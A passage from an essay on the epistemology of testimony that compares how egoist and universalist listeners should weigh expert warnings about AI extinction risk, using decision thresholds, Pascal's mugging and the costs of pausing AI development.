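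The egoist can reach this figure without the engineer's opinion, from what she knows about the systems and her own view of the arguments. To refuse the precaution, she would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the loss will not happen, and her doubts about the engineer do not make her that sure. Fricker's traveller crosses a rotten bridge without believing it is safe, and an egoist can likewise prepare for a disaster without believing it will happen. Hadfield did something similar when he signed the letter.

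The universalist's default weight changes the decision only for someone whose starting probability is near the threshold. The table shows the lowest starting probability at which each listener should pay to prevent a loss of 1,000. As before, each stranger's belief that the loss will happen has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

| Cost of the precaution | Egoist, who gives strangers no weight | Universalist who hears one stranger | Universalist who hears five independent strangers |
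|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.067% | 0.013% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 10% | 6.9% | 1.4% |

With one stranger and a cost of 1, the two listeners act differently only if their initial credence is between 0.067 and 0.1 per cent. Five strangers make more difference, but only if they are independent of one another, which employees of the same company are not.

Whether to act on a warning depends more on the cost of the precaution than on which view the listener holds. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that might never be used, which would cost little compared with stopping AI development for ten years. A listener who starts with a probability of 2 per cent should take a precaution that costs 1 or 10 on either view. If it costs 100, the egoist should refuse, and the universalist should refuse after hearing one stranger but accept after hearing five independent ones. If a precaution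 has only a one in ten chance of preventing the loss, the egoist's thresholds are all ten times higher, so even a precaution that costs 1 requires a probability of 1 per cent.

### Whether this licenses any alarm

This reasoning seems to justify acting on almost any alarm if the threatened loss is big enough. Suppose a stranger tells a woman that a disaster will cost a million units unless she pays him 1 unit now. By this reasoning, she should pay if she thinks there is more than a one in a million chance that he is right. If she refuses, he can raise the figure to a trillion. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging".

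*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares predictions of an AI apocalypse with Christian predictions of the end of the world, which its author considers untrustworthy, and concludes that climate scientists' warnings deserve more credence than those of AI researchers. The author accepts that AI is a risk but thinks climate change should have higher priority.

The resemblance to religious prophecy is weaker evidence against warnings about AI than it may seem. Nobody would be alive to remember a correct prediction of human extinction, so all such predictions that people remember must have failed. Prophets who named a date and were wrong did show that their methods were unreliable, but AI researchers do not use those methods. When someone can describe how a disaster would happen, listeners can examine that account as well as the speaker's tone.

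A better reply to the mugger is that he could have made up a trillion as easily as a million. A larger figure therefore makes his story less believable, and its probability may fall as fast as the loss rises. Warnings about AI are harder to dismiss this way. The loss they describe is enormous, but Coxon and Bengio did not choose its size to make the calculation favor their conclusion.

Precautions can also cause disasters. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thinks the United States should not slow down while its competitors keep advancing. Suppose a pause has a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 units, but a 0.45 per cent chance of causing an equal loss by giving the lead to a more reckless developer. The net benefit is then 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 units, so a pause that sacrifices 1 unit is not worthwhile. When an alarm is baseless, there is often no more reason to expect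 the precaution to prevent the harm than to cause it. People who want a pause therefore need evidence that AI is dangerous and that a pause would make the world safer on balance.

Even precautions that are worth their cost compete for money. If 200 warnings each justify spending 1 unit but a government has only 10, it must decide which ten dangers are the most serious. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* makes this kind of comparison between AI and climate change. The comparison requires probability estimates more precise than "above 0.1 per cent", and a government will have to examine both the arguments and the people who make them to get those estimates.

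A universalist is slightly more exposed to baseless alarms than an egoist, because each new alarm raises her probability of the danger a little. But if she starts at one in a billion, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises that only to 1.5 in a billion. An egoist is also vulnerable if she gives the threat in Pascal's mugging any chance at all, because the mugger can name a loss large enough to make paying him look worthwhile. Both need to cap the size of the losses they count or assign lower probabilities to larger claimed losses.

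### Where the two views still differ

A careful egoist and a modest universalist will usually give similar advice about whether AI will cause human extinction. Each has heard both warnings and reassurances from people with impressive credentials, and each can support easy precautions without believing the warnings. The universalist may be slightly more worried than the egoist if most of the independent opinions she hears are warnings, or slightly less if most are reassurances. Full-weight universalism would give very different advice to someone who had heard only one side, but people have now heard both.

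Egoists and universalists differ more over a warning that nobody has answered yet. Suppose an anonymous poster says that an AI company has switched off a safeguard to release a model on Friday. He claims to work there, but readers can't confirm this, and the company has not replied. He is reporting an observation rather than making a forecast, so an employee could easily know whether it is true, but he may be lying. Foley's argument is about what people believe, not whether they are honest, so a universalist has to add a presumption of honesty like Reid's. She then has some reason to believe the post, and no reassurance has cancelled it.

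Fricker's egoist can also presume that the author is sincere, but not that he is in a position to know about the safeguard. Both listeners would want someone to investigate before Friday. If that is impossible, the universalist has a reason the egoist lacks to support a short delay. The egoist will support one only if what she already knows about the company makes the danger likely enough to justify it.
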